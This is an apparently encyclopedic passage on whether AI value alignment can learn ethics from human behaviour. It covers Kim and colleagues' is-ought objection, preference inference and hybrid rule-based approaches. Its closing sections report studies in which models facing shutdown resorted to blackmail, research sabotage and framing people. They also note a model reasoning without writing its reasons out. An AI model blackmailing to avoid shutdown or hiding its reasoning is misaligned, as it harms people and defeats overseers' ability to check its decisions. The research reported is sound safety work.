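Kim and colleagues illustrate the objection with several systems, including Tay, a chatbot Microsoft built to learn from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut Tay down after users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it began replying in kind. Kim and colleagues treat Tay as a clear example of the naturalistic fallacy, but it is better evidence that imitation reproduces bad conduct. Nobody at Microsoft concluded that racism was acceptable because people on Twitter were racist. Tay would have been polite if its users had been kinder, but that politeness would have been no more justified than its insults were.

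Amazon spent four years on a program to find talent among job applicants' résumés. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the program after finding that it favored men, because it had learned mostly from men's résumés. Part of this failure was factual, since past hiring is a poor record of who would do a job well. Assuming that the old pattern of hiring was worth repeating would be a normative mistake.

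Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers developed a robot wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. Kim and colleagues note that the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street where people jostle each other. They classify the wheelchair as hybrid, meaning anchored with a mimetic component, because the researchers had chosen a setting in which people behaved well. This shows that somebody has to judge which examples are worth learning from. But if every success counts as hybrid because somebody chose good examples, no success can be credited to purely mimetic alignment, and its failures are weaker evidence against it.

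The last two cases use the same data. The MIT Media Lab's Moral Machine website asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and by 2018 it had collected more than 30 million responses. Richard Kim and colleagues used the responses to model how people make such judgments. They committed no fallacy, because their model only described the judgments. Tae Wan Kim, Donaldson and Hooker did suggest that "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate name for the website.

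Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the data to decide what a car should do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker describe the resulting system as relying on the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. If saving the passenger gets the most points, and the option with the most points is right, then saving the passenger is right.

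That argument is valid, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker acknowledge. They doubt its premise that the winning option is right, and cite the Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. They also describe the system as maximizing utility. That is too generous, because rankings do not record how strongly people feel, and an opinion about whom a car should hit does not measure anyone's welfare. These are objections to a moral premise, so the system's designers can answer them only with moral arguments.

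### Bias is a separate problem

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) added evidence about bounded ethicality, the tendency of people to act against their own moral beliefs under influences they often don't notice. Employers who believe in equal treatment may still discriminate because of unconscious associations about race or gender. People favor their own group and can fail to notice misconduct when noticing it would be inconvenient. The 2018 paper had also cited evidence that people who cheat tend to forget the moral rules they broke. Learning values from moral philosophers instead would not solve the problem, because studies have found that irrelevant factors influence their judgments about as much as other people's.

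The logical objection would hold even if all these findings were wrong, because "people do this" would not entail "machines ought to do this" even if everyone behaved perfectly. The findings would still matter if philosophers found a way to derive "ought" from "is", since a machine trained on prejudiced decisions would tend to make prejudiced decisions. The 2021 paper blurs the distinction between the objection and the findings by presenting Tay's failure and algorithmic bias as errors of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

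The two problems also have different solutions. A machine that learned both what people do and what they believe is right could treat some of their behavior as a mistake. Kim and colleagues reply that it would be "viciously circular" to let a learning system generate the principles for judging its own training data. That seems too strong, because in reflective equilibrium, which Kim and Donaldson had recommended to management researchers, people also use some of their judgments to correct other judgments. The more reasonable worry is that if nearly everyone in the data shared a prejudice, the system would have little to correct it with.

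Another argument in the 2021 paper is outdated. Kim and colleagues cited a 1988 claim that purely associative networks cannot move systematically from "Mary loves John" to "John loves Mary". They did not try to settle the debate over this claim, but they took it as a reason to use systems with explicit rules for moral reasoning. Today's language models handle such sentences easily, so the case for explicit moral principles has to rest on how people justify them.

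### "Machines ought to have our values"

Anyone who wants machines to learn values from human behavior can fill the gap between "is" and "ought" with a bridge premise such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues agree that this makes the argument valid and give three replies.

Their 2018 paper says that most people cheat a little, so machines that imitated them would do harm. This is a strong objection if "our values" means "our behavior". It doesn't apply to Russell's proposal, because his machine isn't meant to imitate the official.

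The same paper calls the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. But that is itself a preference, and a machine that inferred people's preferences correctly would learn that they don't want it to copy everything they do. The premise is self-defeating only if it requires machines to adopt every value they observe.

The 2021 paper replies that the original problem will "pop up again at a deeper level", because one can ask which facts justify the conclusion that machines ought to imitate us perfectly. If Hume was right, no facts alone could justify it, but the same is true of "machines ought to be fair" and every other moral principle, including the ones Kim and colleagues prefer. The bridge premise therefore needs a moral defense, and this objection doesn't rule one out.

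A defender can therefore accept the logical point and argue openly for a better premise. One such premise is that machines ought to help people get what they want when this harms nobody else. If a patient's behavior shows that she wants to go home, and this would harm nobody else, then the machine ought to help her go home. This argument does not commit the fallacy, although someone might reject the first premise or doubt that the machine has understood the patient. The 2021 paper concedes that learning from behavior does not automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate the norms that a machine learns.

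Gabriel takes this open approach. He accepts the distinction between facts and values, and says that a machine cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, since people could be mistaken. Designers who want a machine to learn from a moral expert have to choose the expert, and those who prefer large datasets have to decide whether to include plainly unethical people. Gabriel starts from the premise that people are free and equal and that nobody should simply impose their values on others. He considers three ways to find fair principles on that basis: looking for an existing consensus, perhaps on human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position or moral beliefs; and combining individual views by voting or deliberation.

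This commits no fallacy either, because the demand for fairness is a normative premise. Donaldson can't easily object to this form of argument, since he and Dunfee also asked what people would agree to without knowing their place in the economy. The remaining disagreement is about ethics. Gabriel wants principles that people with different moral views can endorse, while Kim and colleagues want principles that ethical theory can justify. Gabriel could say that their approach risks imposing a contested theory, and they could answer that a fair procedure also rests on a moral theory that some people reject.

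### Can a machine find out what people want?

Even a good bridge premise about preferences is useless if the machine cannot discover them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone does not determine a person's preferences. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior, mistakes included. The pair fits a pattern of behavior π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

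Suppose a woman orders soup every day. She may like soup and choose what she likes, hate soup and always choose what she likes least, or not care and order it by reflex. More observation will not show which explanation is right, because the theorem assumes that the machine already has an exact description of what she would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The strange explanations are simple by this measure because they require little beyond a description of the behavior, whereas a realistic account has to separate the woman's tastes from her errors. A realistic account also has an opposite of similar complexity, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her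 wants. This part of the result is less formal than the theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the machine needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation, and called their result an instance of Hume's problem. Their problem is different from Donaldson's. The woman's wants are facts about her, even if nobody can discover them without assuming something about how rational she is. If the machine knew that she liked soup, its designers would still have to show that it ought to help her get some. People routinely make assumptions about each other's rationality and often agree, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, about who is being irrational. Designers could build those shared assumptions into the machine.

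*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) develops a proposal of this kind, arguing that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of a person's values from others. For instance, if a man values his health and believes running is good for him, he probably values running. This assumption would exclude many of the strange explanations. But the paper leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Once the machine knows both what the smoker wants and what they would want if they knew the truth, more evidence about the smoker will not show which it ought to serve.

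*The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a choice between two options might express a deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that we cannot determine which from any amount of behavioral data. It also says that methods that assume people have a utility function, a single scale for ranking outcomes, only move the is-ought gap, because the assumption is a hidden normative commitment. Both claims confuse questions of fact with questions of value. Whether someone chose on a whim is a question of psychology, however hard to answer, and so is whether a utility function describes them well. Designers make the normative commitment when they decide that a machine ought to maximize that function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) more modestly complains that alignment researchers have no concrete theory of human values and adopt one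 from economics without defending it. This is close to Donaldson's complaint about theories of the firm.

### Donaldson's case against preferences

The two AI papers make little use of Donaldson's earlier work on facts and values. The 2018 paper cites neither "When Integration Fails" nor the 2012 article on corporate governance. The 2021 paper cites both once, among works that show disagreement about how robust the naturalistic fallacy is, and takes its statement of the is-ought gap from Singer. The AI objection therefore draws the same distinction between facts and values as the older work but does not depend on its arguments about triangles and circles or corporate governance.

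Donaldson made the connection explicit later in 2021, in "How Values Ground Value Creation". He cited the second AI paper as an example of combining observed preferences with ethical theory, and presented the naturalistic fallacy as the reverse of the normativistic fallacy. The article also contains his most direct argument against treating preferences as a moral foundation. In rational choice theory, the standard economic model of decisions, preferring one thing to another means valuing it more. Donaldson objects that a preference does not supply a reason that justifies a choice. On his account of practical reasoning, only an intrinsic value can complete a justification.

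He cites Amartya Sen's article "Rational Fools" (1977), which argued that commitment is not an ordinary preference. Suppose a man stops buying a shirt he loves because the factory mistreats its workers. A machine that looked only at his purchases might record a change of taste and recommend another shirt from the same factory. A better machine would detect the boycott. But if it treated every preference as a taste, it would weigh his moral conviction against other people's liking for cheap shirts without addressing whether he is right about the factory.

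Donaldson also imagines an island on which one person owns everything and ninety-nine others own nothing. The arrangement may be Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but Donaldson calls it little better than a slave state. The example is effective against the view that efficiency is enough, but weaker against preferences in general, since a machine that counted everyone's preferences equally would probably take some of the land from the owner.

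Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences, the preferences people show through their choices, apply more widely. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to hurt others. Gabriel, drawing on Sen, adds that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. If the ninety-nine islanders had stopped hoping for land of their own, a machine that served their preferences might leave the owner in charge.

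Donaldson does not conclude that designers should ignore preferences. He notes that the public has to accept self-driving cars before it will use them. In the Moral Machine survey, people on average chose to spare athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. He calls these preferences biased because they conflict with equal human worth. People also favored children over the very old, which he thinks may not be wrong. The survey records these preferences in the same way, so it cannot show designers which ones to follow.

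## Whether combining principles with observed facts escapes the objection

In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues proposed hybrid alignment, in which designers take the standard from ethical theory and apply it to facts learned from observation. Thomas Arnold and colleagues had proposed an earlier hybrid in 2017, in which designers use written ethical rules to constrain what a machine learns by inverse reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues largely agreed, but asked what the machine would still be learning within those constraints. If it were learning norms, the is-ought gap would reappear. In their own version, learning from observation "does none of the normative work".

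### Testing an ambulance's plan

The method begins with an action plan, which states what an agent will do and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. Hooker and Kim worked out how to write such plans in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in a 2018 conference paper. The later paper with Donaldson credits the method to them.

One of their examples is an ambulance. If the ambulance drives itself, the agent is whoever designs its software. Let C(a) mean that an ambulance under agent a's control can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights, and let A(a) mean that a will have it use them. The plan is:

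C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

The arrow means that a regards C as justifying A, not that C logically entails A. The plan covers every trip that a siren would shorten, including the drive back to the garage.

Kim and colleagues test the plan with the generalization principle, which says that a rational agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still applied. Someone who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it.

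For the ambulance, the principle yields a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical:

◇ₐP[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The part beginning with ∀x supposes that everyone adopts the plan. So the designer must be able to rationally believe that a siren could still speed up the ambulance if every ambulance used its siren on every trip, emergency or not.

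Whether that is so depends on other drivers. Researchers could ask them whether they would keep pulling over if they knew that most sirens meant nothing urgent. If most drivers said they would ignore the siren, the designer would have evidence against the test proposition, and could reason as follows:

1. The plan is ethical only if the test proposition is true.
2. The test proposition is false.
3. Therefore, the plan is not ethical.

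The argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because its first premise is normative and comes from ethical theory. The survey supports only the second premise. The designer could then try a narrower plan, such as using the siren only in emergencies, which would probably pass because drivers would still have a reason to make way. Even the original plan might pass in a city where drivers always pulled over out of habit. The different facts would change the verdict on the plan but not the principle.

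Kim and colleagues add two more principles. The utility principle requires an action that the agent can rationally believe will produce at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that satisfies the other principles. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe conflicts with another person's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Dragging a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen satisfies the autonomy principle, because she meant to cross only if no car was coming.

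These tests are necessary conditions, and Kim and colleagues do not say the list is complete. A plan that fails any of them is unethical, but one that passes all three could still be wrong for another reason.

### What designers still have to decide

A survey alone cannot show that a test proposition is false. In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues argue that braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind, because one can rationally believe that a collision might not happen, even if avoiding it is improbable. By that standard, the ambulance's designer could rationally believe that drivers might keep yielding to sirens, even if the survey made this seem improbable. Kim and colleagues need a stricter standard for the siren than for the brakes, or a rule about how improbable something must be before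 an agent has to disregard it. Such a rule would settle how much risk one person may impose on another, which is a moral question.

The utility principle raises a similar difficulty about preferences. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has to join a busy road. In some places drivers push in without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. Designers can find out which kind of place the car is in by asking people there what driving they consider acceptable. The answers matter because they help predict accidents, and designers can use them without assuming that popular opinion about driving is right.

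Preferences would matter more if the designer had to weigh a short delay for many passengers against a small risk of injury to one pedestrian. Kim and colleagues take utility to be what an agent is rationally committed to valuing, such as happiness, rather than what people generally value. On that definition, people's choices are imperfect evidence of what makes them happy. If the designer instead defined utility as the satisfaction of preferences, the survey would measure the goal itself, and the designer would have to defend the bridge premise that machines ought to give people what they want. The designer must also decide whether to add up everyone's utility or give priority to the worst off. Kim and colleagues mention the second option, which they associate with Rawls, but use the simple sum for brevity.

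So they are right that observation contributes nothing normative to their method, provided that somebody has already made these decisions. It therefore matters what supports the principles.

### What supports the principles

Kim and colleagues say they are only showing how principles and observations fit together, not defending the principles, but they do sketch a rationale from Kant's tradition. To act freely is to act for reasons, and anyone who thinks certain reasons justify an action must, to be consistent, accept that they would justify it for anybody else in the same position. The argument for autonomy applies this to interference. If I override your plans for some reason, I must accept that you could override mine for the same reason, so I would be deciding not to do what I have decided to do.

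That argument leaves out a step. A chess player can accept that her opponent has as good a reason to try to win as she does, and still try to stop him. The shoplifter could likewise accept that other people would be justified in stealing, and be glad that few of them do. Consistency requires him to judge others as he judges himself. The generalization principle also requires that his reasons still hold if everyone acts on them, and that requirement needs a further argument.

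In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch raised a more general problem for attempts to base morality on the nature of action. Even if behavior counts as action only when the agent's reasons meet certain standards, someone can ask why they ought to be an agent in that sense rather than something very similar with lower standards. This is close to Hume's question, since these attempts would have to derive what people ought to do from a claim about what action is.

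The generalization principle also seems to condemn some innocent plans. Suppose a woman takes the six o'clock train because she wants a quiet carriage and that train is nearly empty. If everyone who wanted quiet took it for that reason, it would be full, so her plan fails as the shoplifter's does. She might say she would switch trains if this one filled up, but the shoplifter could say he would stop if the shop hired a guard. Critics of Kant have long used cases like this, and his defenders usually reply by describing the agent's reasons more carefully. But a designer who chooses a description because it gives the acceptable answer is relying on a moral judgment about the case as well as on the principle.

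None of this shows that Kim and colleagues commit the naturalistic fallacy, since an undefended moral principle is still a moral principle. But they call their principles "independently justified", and that justification has to come from the ethical theory they cite, parts of which are still disputed.

### Whether a survey can revise a principle

If a judgment about a commuter can count against a principle, perhaps millions of judgments about self-driving cars can too. Donaldson seems to allow this in his 2021 article on value creation. He writes that differences in people's preferences "may identify a need to sometimes relax" the principle of equal human worth. His examples are the preferences for children over the very old and for law-abiding pedestrians over those who break the law.

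If designers relaxed the principle *because* most respondents favored children, they would be deriving a norm from a fact about opinion. Donaldson would then have given up the position he had defended since the 1990s, and the same survey would also seem to justify designing cars to spare executives over homeless people.

The best reply is that a survey can prompt a revision without justifying it. Donaldson uses the word "identify", and evidence can help a person identify a problem without solving it. The preference for children might lead a designer to notice that a child usually has far more life to lose, or that an eighty-year-old has already had opportunities that the child has not. Those are reasons to treat the two differently, and they would be just as good if the survey had shown the opposite preference. There seems to be no comparable reason for preferring executives.

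This reply fits Donaldson's view that intrinsic values limit one another, as when the harm of shouting "fire" in a crowded theater limits freedom of speech. On this view, another value, fairness between people at different stages of life, might limit how designers apply equal worth.

Whether an automated car should consider the age of potential victims is still open to argument. In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving rejected any choice among victims based on age. The commission may have been wrong, but a survey finding that its position was unpopular would not show that.

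The conclusion of the 2021 AI paper creates the same difficulty by describing conscience as something that "adjusts ethical principles systematically to empirical observations". Read literally, this contradicts the claim that observation contributes nothing normative. Kim and colleagues probably mean that conscience adjusts how people apply principles, as when facts about drivers change the rule for using a siren but leave the generalization principle unchanged.

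### Whether ethical decisions need a rule-based program

Kim and colleagues based their second argument against relying on machine learning on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and analytical. They cited research that links unethical decisions to System 1 and finds that people often behave better when they switch to System 2. Because learning systems resemble System 1, they argued, values learned this way are especially vulnerable to unethical decisions. They concluded that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions "must be rule-based", like older programs whose rules people write by hand.

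The psychological evidence was always weak support for this, because it compares the same people when hurried and unhurried, and that difference need not apply to neural networks. The argument is also based on the systems of 2021. Many neural models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, consider alternatives and correct their own mistakes.

Learned systems have also produced proofs that meet the strictest standard of explicit reasoning. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He made it with Claude, a neural model built by the AI company Anthropic (Cornelißen, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after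 several independent checking programs had confirmed it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A learned system can therefore take part in long, rigorous, rule-governed reasoning.

The programs that checked the proof do follow fixed rules, so the case offers some support for a hybrid in which a learned system proposes answers and a rule-based one checks them. But the checkers could confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement only because experts had already agreed on how to state the hypothesis formally. No comparable agreement exists on the generalization principle. A program could check that a verdict follows from the principle without showing that anyone should accept the principle.

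A better argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect them. The generalization principle tests a plan together with the reasons behind it, so designers need to know the machine's actual reasons. In a hand-written program, they can read the condition for using the siren in the code. A neural model's written reasoning may omit part of what led to its decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model's stated reasons were not the ones that led to its decision, designers would be testing the wrong plan.

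### Teaching written principles to learned systems

Anthropic now writes principles in ordinary language and trains a neural model to follow them, which Kim and colleagues did not envisage. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes, in about 20,000 words, the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have. In *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss how Anthropic uses the document in both supervised learning, where a model learns from examples, and reinforcement learning. According to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), an earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, whereas the new one relies more on judgment about particular situations.

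The standard here is a text about how Claude should behave, not a record of how people do behave, so this is not mimetic alignment. It isn't the 2021 paper's hybrid either, because nobody derives a test proposition for each action. Where a machine's values come from is a separate question from how it acquires them, though Kim and colleagues had presented learning from people and programming with rules as the two main approaches.

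A written principle is also not necessarily justified. "Anthropic intends Claude to be honest" is a descriptive statement, like "Organization ABC values fairness" in Donaldson's hiring example.

Training on principles seems to work better than training on good behavior alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal unethically. In one, a model facing shutdown could blackmail the person responsible by threatening to expose an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

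The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of conversations did equally well. In these, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on the constitution. The set contained 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest set of temptations contained about 85 million. Its quality depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

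In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit Kim and colleagues' emphasis on reasons, but they don't support the demand for a rule-based program, since every model in the study was a neural network. They also come from a limited set of tests on mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test. Seven months later, however, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

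Some fixes do carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures.

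An explicit rule avoids part of this problem because it applies wherever its conditions hold, but the system still has to recognize those conditions. An ambulance programmed to use its siren only in emergencies would probably rely on a learned component to distinguish them from routine transfers.

All these experiments test training methods rather than the is-ought claim. Kutasov and colleagues had decided that blackmail was wrong before they counted how often a model attempted it. If plain demonstrations had worked better than explanations, that would have been a reason to train on demonstrations, but it would not have shown that people's behavior is the right standard. If another company wrote a constitution that required its model to flatter customers, and used the same methods successfully, its tests would show that the model flattered reliably. The company would still have to explain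 why a model ought to flatter anyone.
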